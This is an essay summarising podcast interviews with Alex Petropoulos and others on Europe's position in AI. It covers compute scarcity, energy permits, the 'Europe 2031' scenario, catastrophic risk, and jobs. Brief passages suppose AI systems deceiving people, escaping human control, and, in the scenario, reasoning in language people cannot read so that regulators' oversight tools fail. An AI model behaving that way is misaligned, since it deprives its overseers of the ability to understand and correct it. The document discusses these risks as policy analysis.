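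He is right that these harms are easier to observe, and that people can work on them without agreeing about superintelligence. But his account of AI safety is a caricature. Qiu, for example, had wanted experiments on whether models learn to deceive people, which has nothing to do with gods. And the religious tone in how people talk doesn't show that they are wrong.

People who take the extreme outcomes seriously can rightly reply to Wang that a small chance of a very large loss can deserve attention even when a middling outcome is much more likely. Suppose AI has a 99 per cent chance of turning out well and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. A government would be reckless to prepare only for the good outcome, even though forecasters should still predict it.

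This reasoning can go too far. If the imagined loss is eternal torture, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it can seem to outweigh everything else, and that is not a sensible way to set a budget. But this is no reason to ignore a danger with a 1 per cent probability.

Yeoh reasons this way about good outcomes. When he and Ritchie discussed how to spend an imaginary $10 billion, he wanted to back perhaps 10,000 unusual ideas because one or two might transform the world, though he expected 9,000 to fail. If a small chance of an enormous gain justifies spending money, the same reasoning seems to justify spending it to reduce a small chance of an enormous loss.

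Wang softened his position in the quick-fire round, saying AI existential risk was perhaps correctly rated, though probably overrated by Californians. He said being tortured forever "seems pretty bad", so it was good that some people worried about it, as long as others worried about what AI does to people's minds every day. Yeoh replied that people deep in the subject should think about other things and that everyone else should think about it a little. He had told Qiu something similar in 2023.

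Wang also asked how Londoners talk about AI. Yeoh said there was some Californian-style talk and some concern about bias, but people had started asking about electricity in the previous two or three months. He argued that if AI basically turns energy into intelligence, a country that can't build power stations has a problem. He said Britain had the technology but seemed to lack the permits.

Wang thought China adds one or two times Britain's total energy supply every year, though he no longer kept track of the figures. Yeoh had given Ritchie a similar comparison. On Then Do Better, he says China built over 200 gigawatts of clean power in the first half of 2025, about as much as the United States wants to build in five years. Wang doubted that London could stay a leader in AI while power lines and data centres were so hard to build. Home building in the city had nearly collapsed, and Heathrow's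 third runway had been in planning for about 20 years.

Yeoh agreed that Britain would fall behind over 20 or 30 years unless it fixed some of this. He blamed the planning system, which dates from 1948. A developer who meets the rules in France or Germany can build, but in Britain local politicians can stop a scheme that meets every rule. Central government can still step in after they approve one, so builders are never certain that a scheme will go ahead. Parliament could replace this system with zoning, or the government could pay residents to accept new buildings, which Yeoh thought would be harder. His more hopeful idea was to put small nuclear reactors next to small data centres. When Wang asked whether people would accept reactors all over the country, Yeoh said it was "unlikely, but not zero".

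Yeoh and Wang had a strong case that energy and permits deserve more attention, which fits what Willemyns wanted for data centres in 2024. But these bottlenecks have little to do with whether advanced AI is dangerous. If Britain refuses to connect a data centre to the grid, the company can build it in another country, so British planning law affects where AI runs much more than how capable it becomes.

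AI came up again when they discussed writing. Wang used to retype passages by writers he admired, and Yeoh had just copied out some of Wang's prose by hand. Yeoh admired Wang's dashes and his way of arranging things in threes, a device he said "unfortunately chat has made" less common. He presumably meant that ChatGPT uses it so much that writers now avoid it. Wang wasn't bothered, saying that as a Trinitarian he was fine with anything in threes. Patrick House had feared that after ten years with a robot editor he would hear the robot in his head, and a writer who cuts a good sentence because it sounds like ChatGPT already has a version of that problem.

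## Alex Petropoulos on Europe, AI risk and work, September 2026

Wang had wanted to hear more about futures between utopia and hell. In September 2026 Yeoh interviewed Alex Petropoulos, who had helped write a scenario of that kind. Petropoulos is chief of staff at Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank that works to prepare Europe for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI was the main subject this time. The transcript on Then Do Better is AI-assisted and may contain errors, so some of the wording below may be slightly off.

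### The scenario "Europe 2031"

"Europe 2031" came out on 11 June 2026. Petropoulos wrote it with Daan Juijn, Stan van Baarsen, Judith Dada, Lily Stelling, Philip Fox and Michiel Bakker, a group of researchers, think-tankers and investors. The writer Tom Chivers turned their material into a story in which Europe misjudges how fast AI will move, how much it will change and how easily Europeans can catch up.

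Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) gives the plot year by year. In 2027 an open-source model with strong hacking skills sets off a wave of ransomware. The attacks do the most damage to organisations that had switched to European AI, because their defences run on weaker models. In 2028 AI systems stop reasoning in language that people can read, which breaks the tools regulators rely on. By 2029 computing power is so scarce that Washington rations frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) by country and halves most of Europe's allocation. In 2030 an American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories. In 2031 Europe's last remaining leverage is ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that the chip industry can't do without, and the White House demands control of it.

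According to Europe 2031's *About* (2026), the story is "not meant to be a prediction" and the exact dates don't matter. Petropoulos told Yeoh that the group had fudged some of them to keep the story working. But something like the story's rationing happened almost at once. On 12 June the American government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most capable models, and the company switched them off for everyone (Nič, *Evropa a špičková AI*, 2026). The order did not specifically target Europe. Petropoulos, apparently referring to this episode, called it a hint of what could come.

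Yeoh asked why the group had written fiction, and suggested that only three people ever read a 40-page policy paper. Petropoulos said they wanted readers to "feel the AGI". They had hoped to reach the 2,000 or 3,000 most influential people in a country, and reached many more. Hundreds of people wrote to them. Some had cried at the end, and the mother of a three-year-old asked what she could do to stop the story from coming true.

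He also called the method "epistemically impure". A policy paper gives reasons a reader can check, while a story can make a future feel likely without giving any reason to think it is. Petropoulos thought people should use the method only if they are really confident they are right, and said his group had been confident enough. Yeoh compared the group to the campaigners against slavery, who also started as a small minority, but added that a minority that turns out to be wrong can do a lot of damage.

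Confidence is a weak safeguard, since people who are wrong can be just as confident. Petropoulos was also less sure of the details than his own test seems to require. When Yeoh asked which prediction was most likely to come true and which was probably wrong, he chose the shortage of computing power both times. He called the group's solutions "crap" and hoped other people would think of better ones. He was confident mainly that Europe is underestimating AI, and a reader in tears may not separate that claim from the rest of the plot.

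### Compute and dependence on America

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, matters in the story because it offers a weak country an easy way to become important. Petropoulos said that competing in AI research costs billions and will probably fail, but a country can just build a data centre. He expected compute to stay scarce. Chips normally lose value with age, but some have become more valuable because better models can do more valuable work on the same chip.

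The European Union has just under 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and the United States about 75 per cent, according to Nič. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) puts guaranteed access to foreign frontier models ahead of having a European one. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reports that the strategy aims for 15 per cent of global compute by 2030. Nič says the strategy proposes a bargain in which a European country offers an AI company land, electricity and a fast permit, and the company promises by contract to give the country the same access to its models as its domestic customers get. If the company breaks the promise, it loses its favourable electricity supply or, in the extreme case, its chips.

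Petropoulos thought it silly to pretend that Europe could become self-sufficient in AI within 10 or 20 years. He compared American models to the American security umbrella, which Europe also imports. He wanted Europe to have something to bargain with, such as factories that could build things for the Americans.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected, in *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry*, that a data centre in Ireland full of American chips, running American models on American cloud software, leaves Europe as dependent as before. The US government could still order a company to switch off a model, wherever the servers are, but a company with tens of billions of euros in European buildings would have something to lose too. The arrangement gives Europe some leverage, though not independence, and only for as long as compute is scarce. Petropoulos acknowledged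 that Europe's investment on the ground could become redundant if rockets get cheap enough to put data centres in orbit.

In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron says he would rather Europe focused on using AI well, which he thinks requires the most useful models, not necessarily the most powerful. So far buyers don't seem to see much difference between the two. Nič cites the strategy's estimate that the market pays a hundred times more for access to American frontier models than for a European "fast follower".

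### Slow institutions and von der Leyen's speech

Nobody in "Europe 2031" acts in bad faith. Petropoulos said that at every step people do what looks sensible within the limits they think they have. Yeoh gave an example from housing. A fire department reasonably asks for room for its ladders, every other interested party asks for something equally reasonable, and in the end nobody can afford to build anything.

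Petropoulos said that if AI turns out to be a fairly normal technology, Europe should carry out the economic reforms recommended by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, and it will probably be fine. But those reforms take five to ten years to work, and if AI moves faster, Europe also needs protection in the meantime. Electricity shows how long the delays can be. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) said Europe had installed more than 80 gigawatts of renewable capacity the year before, while six times as much was still waiting for a grid connection.

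Yeoh wondered whether Europe might need "a tiny bit less democracy" to defend democracy. Petropoulos agreed there was a tension. He complained that Europeans talk about their values without ranking them or saying which they would give up, but he didn't offer a ranking himself. He also warned against building without public consent. American companies had put up data centres with few restrictions and now faced a backlash. He thought Europe could avoid this by giving local communities a share of the tax revenue.

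A speech on 16 September by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, encouraged him. By his account, she talked about loss of control over AI and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. She also raised the possibility that Europe's enemies would have the technology and Europe wouldn't. He said that a year earlier he would have laughed at anyone who predicted this.

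The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a short official list of quotations and initiatives, supports the general picture. Von der Leyen said that Europe must address AI's risks to unlock its possibilities. The list includes neither recursive self-improvement nor loss of control, but it is too brief to show that she left them out. It does include a plan to bring the main AI companies together to discuss how Europe can support their efforts "to pace the frontier". Petropoulos didn't mention this plan, which is about slowing down, and most of his interview was about catching up.

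### Why he gave up on a European frontier lab

Petropoulos had been involved with proposals for a "CERN for AI", a public laboratory modelled on the physics centre near Geneva. He changed his mind about using one to compete at the frontier because he couldn't answer the question "what's the plan for GPT-N plus one?" Physicists can use one particle accelerator for decades, but a frontier model soon falls behind. OpenAI and Anthropic use the income from one model to help pay for the next. Nič puts their combined revenue at about $100 billion a year, up from $4 billion two years earlier, and European developers earn less than 2 per cent of that. A government that paid for one excellent model would therefore have to find money for the next almost immediately.

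He said that training a competitive model would now cost €780 billion, attributing the figure to the strategy by Schnitzer and colleagues. The amount is about right, but he seems to have misdescribed what it covers. Nič reports the estimate as roughly €800 billion for the first three years of a serious attempt to catch up, which would presumably cover several models. That weakens his point a little, because the budget would include the first successor or two. The laboratory would still need new funding in the fourth year, unless it was earning enough by then to support itself. The strategy also gives a separate figure of €1.3 trillion for data centres by 2030, according to medianet's *Experten legen Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb vor* (2026).

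European governments haven't given up on the idea. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a public-private laboratory that should open in the second quarter of 2027 with initial funding of just over €1 billion. That is about an eight-hundredth of the catch-up estimate, and Schnitzer and colleagues think a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst path. trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reports that in November von der Leyen put the need at €500 billion, for compute and frontier models among other things. She wanted the money to come from private investors as well as the EU budget.

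A small laboratory makes more sense if it doesn't try to match the American companies. Petropoulos still supported public research in areas that would make Europe more resilient or competitive, perhaps through a European version of DARPA, the American defence agency that funds ambitious research. He also admired ARIA, Britain's equivalent, though he said its "vibes" were so good that people should be wary of their own enthusiasm. Yeoh, drawing on earlier episodes with Alec Stapp, Stian Westlake and Michael Nielsen, said that a funder with even moderately risky projects shouldn't expect more than one in ten to succeed. He would be content if every ARIA project failed. That is generous, because outsiders can't tell whether a funder with nothing but failures was bold or just chose badly.

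### Loss of control and misuse

Yeoh divided catastrophic risk from AI into two kinds. In the first, people build an intelligence far beyond their own and can't control it. Humans become like mice, or octopuses, as he preferred, and disappear because the new intelligence doesn't care about them. He said this sounded like science fiction to many people he knew. In the second, a powerful tool lets malicious people do much more harm at much lower cost, for example by making a pandemic. Yeoh thought almost everyone found the second kind more convincing, since it doesn't require superintelligence.

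Petropoulos took both loss of control and misuse seriously, but he admitted that he thought about them less than he perhaps should and that tweets had informed most of his opinions. He said it would be foolish to rule out disaster from loss of control, though he could see ways of building the technology that end well if people deliberately choose them. He regarded misuse as a "force multiplier" for dangers that already exist, and said that friends who used to worry about biological weapons were now "really, really worried".

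He also said that he ignores the fastest scenarios of AI progress because Europe could do nothing about them. Like Aschenbrenner when he set aside the doomed world in 2021, he was choosing what to work on, not judging what is likely. On the "Europe 2031" website, Petropoulos and his co-authors write more bluntly that they see "a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong", which in the worst cases would mean human extinction. They wrote mostly about sovereignty because they think a Europe without leverage couldn't reduce these risks.

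Yeoh was more optimistic. He said people have long had terrifying capabilities, and that an evil person could have done far more damage in the past 10 or 20 years than anyone has. He put this down to "a complicated set of reasons" that he thought should still hold.

Historically, very few people have had both the desire and the ability to kill on a large scale. AI could give more people the ability, even if no more people have the desire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to cause mass deaths and one person in 1,000 has the skill to do it. On average, one of those 1,000 is dangerous. If AI gives the skill to one person in ten, 100 of them are. Yeoh's own description of misuse included AI making harm easier, so to justify his optimism he needs to explain why that won't matter much.

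He might have found one in tacit knowledge, which he brought up later in the episode. This is know-how that people learn through practice and contact with others and can't fully write down. Someone with perfect instructions for growing a virus may still lack the practical skill to do it. Tacit knowledge is less of a barrier to hacking, because an attacker can test each attempt on a computer within seconds. Defenders can use AI too, but their protection depends on which models they have, which is why the ransomware in "Europe 2031" does most damage to organisations with weaker ones.

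### Proofs and drug trials

Petropoulos also expected AI to transform mathematics before medicine because proofs are easier to check. An AI system can try thousands of proofs and discard the failures if a computer can check each one. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, makes this possible. Developers can also use these checks during training to identify a model's correct answers. Petropoulos expected progress to be faster than anyone thinks in such "verifiable" fields and slower elsewhere.

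He has a background in mathematics and was thrilled that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. He also passed on a rumour that AI had already solved two and a half of the others. He urged listeners to register their predictions about P versus NP while they could. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

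AI's progress is uneven even within mathematics. Petropoulos said that algebraists had shaped Lean to suit themselves, and that his friends who study graphs (networks of points and lines) found it hard to use. He was watching whether AI could do as well in their field. If it did, he would be far more hopeful about the rest of science. Yeoh guessed that AI would soon write its own version of Lean for them.

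Neither Yeoh nor Petropoulos saw a way to avoid testing drugs on people. Yeoh, who knows the industry from his day job, said that trials take eight to ten years on average from the first human patient. He thought six to eight years should be easy to achieve, but one or two would be a very big jump. Suppose that finding a drug takes five years and testing it takes nine. An AI that found the drug instantly would cut the total from 14 years to nine. Better choices of drug could mean fewer failed trials, but each success would still take nine years. Petropoulos concluded that reforming clinical trials has become much more important because there will be so many more drugs to test.

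### Theatre, jobs and comparative advantage

Yeoh asked what becomes scarce once intelligence is abundant, and suggested tacit knowledge, such as a carpenter's skill or what people pick up at a meetup. Petropoulos added the chance conversations through which scientists share ideas. He joked that his own job was safe because he talks to people all day.

Yeoh thought theatre was safe too, and that people in the humanities should worry less than they do. He said AI may speed up some scriptwriting, but audiences dislike that, and perhaps half of art is the tacit knowledge that comes with the artist. Even if AI matched human style and taste, he expected audiences to find the result less satisfying. Later he pointed out that more people play chess than ever, though computers play it better than any human.

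Chess is good evidence that people will keep doing things that machines do better. It is weaker evidence that they will be paid for it, because most chess players earn nothing from the game. Yeoh conceded that few people make much money in theatre either. The preference for human work also depends on knowing who made it, and an audience that can see an actor is human can't tell whether a person wrote the second draft.

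Petropoulos uses AI in his own writing. He likes to ramble to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for about 15 minutes on a difficult topic and let it sort out what he said. He finds writing itself "excruciating", but he thinks the pain is useful because he can learn from it that a blog post should have been a tweet. He said the right time to start is after an idea has developed but before enthusiasm fades. Yeoh recognised this from writing plays, which he can kill by showing them to people too early.

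Yeoh disliked the attention people give to AI taking jobs and asked what ordinary people should think about instead. Petropoulos wanted better measurement, because almost nobody has reliable numbers on AI and employment. He also recommended the idea of comparative advantage, which is that people should do the work for which they give up the least of other things. He argued that even if AI is better than people at everything, it will do the things it is much better at and leave the rest. He had seen something similar as captain of Warwick University's team in the video game Overwatch, which won by building odd strategies around players who were good with only one character.

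In an invented example, an AI with a robot body can write 100 reports or make ten care visits in an hour, while a person can write two reports or make one visit. The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for each visit it makes, while the person gives up only two. So the person should make the visits and the AI should write the reports.

The person has work, but the argument doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an hour of the AI costs $100, it can make visits for $10 each. Nobody who is happy with a robot will pay a person more than that, so the person earns at most $10 an hour. If the AI's price falls to $10 an hour, the person earns at most $1. Visits are still the best use of the person's time, since an hour spent writing two reports would bring in 20 cents.

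A shortage of compute or a preference for people could keep the wage up. A shortage would keep AI expensive, so the crunch that Petropoulos fears for Europe might protect some European workers. A patient who wants a human visitor may pay far more than the price of a robot, just as Yeoh expects audiences to pay for human actors. Yeoh's argument about taste is therefore a stronger reason to expect high wages than comparative advantage is, but only in jobs where customers care who does the work.

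Yeoh didn't think money would be enough. He said enthusiasts for universal basic income forget that jobs have always given people meaning, often through ordinary usefulness more than art. He thought this helped explain why medicine and teaching remain popular with young people, many of whom feel their chances of meaningful work are shrinking. When asked to imagine a Tuesday in 2050, Petropoulos described walking to a bakery, meeting friends in the park and eating a croissant, which he could do because an injection had cured his lactose intolerance. He still wanted a job, either supervising asteroid mining or playing pranks on people all day.

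### Overrated and underrated

Petropoulos called recursive self-improvement overrated. He said it might still happen, but people outside the laboratories are far too confident about it when they can't see where the bottlenecks are. Yeoh thought a little of it was happening, and said he would not put it over 50 per cent, "probably 5%". It is unclear what the figure measures. He may have meant the chance that a full cycle has begun, the chance that one ever will, or the share of AI research that AI now does. As an estimate of that share, 5% would seem low, because "Europe 2031" said in June that AI already produced most of the software at the leading laboratories.

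Petropoulos said AGI was both overrated and underrated because the people who discuss it are too sure of themselves and everyone else should discuss it more. He thought enthusiasts overrate open-source AI and neglect the safety technology that would have to exist before anyone could release powerful models freely.

Petropoulos used to support Andrew Yang, the American politician who campaigned for a universal basic income, but he now considered the policy overrated because politicians would keep promising to raise the payment. Yeoh added that recent small trials had been disappointing. Petropoulos called a tax on compute "super overrated" and said he would tax land and consumption first. He thought prediction markets were underrated without sports betting and overrated with it. He also considered effective altruism overrated, especially in its continental European form. He said science fiction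 was underrated because he had been enjoying some Harry Potter fan fiction.
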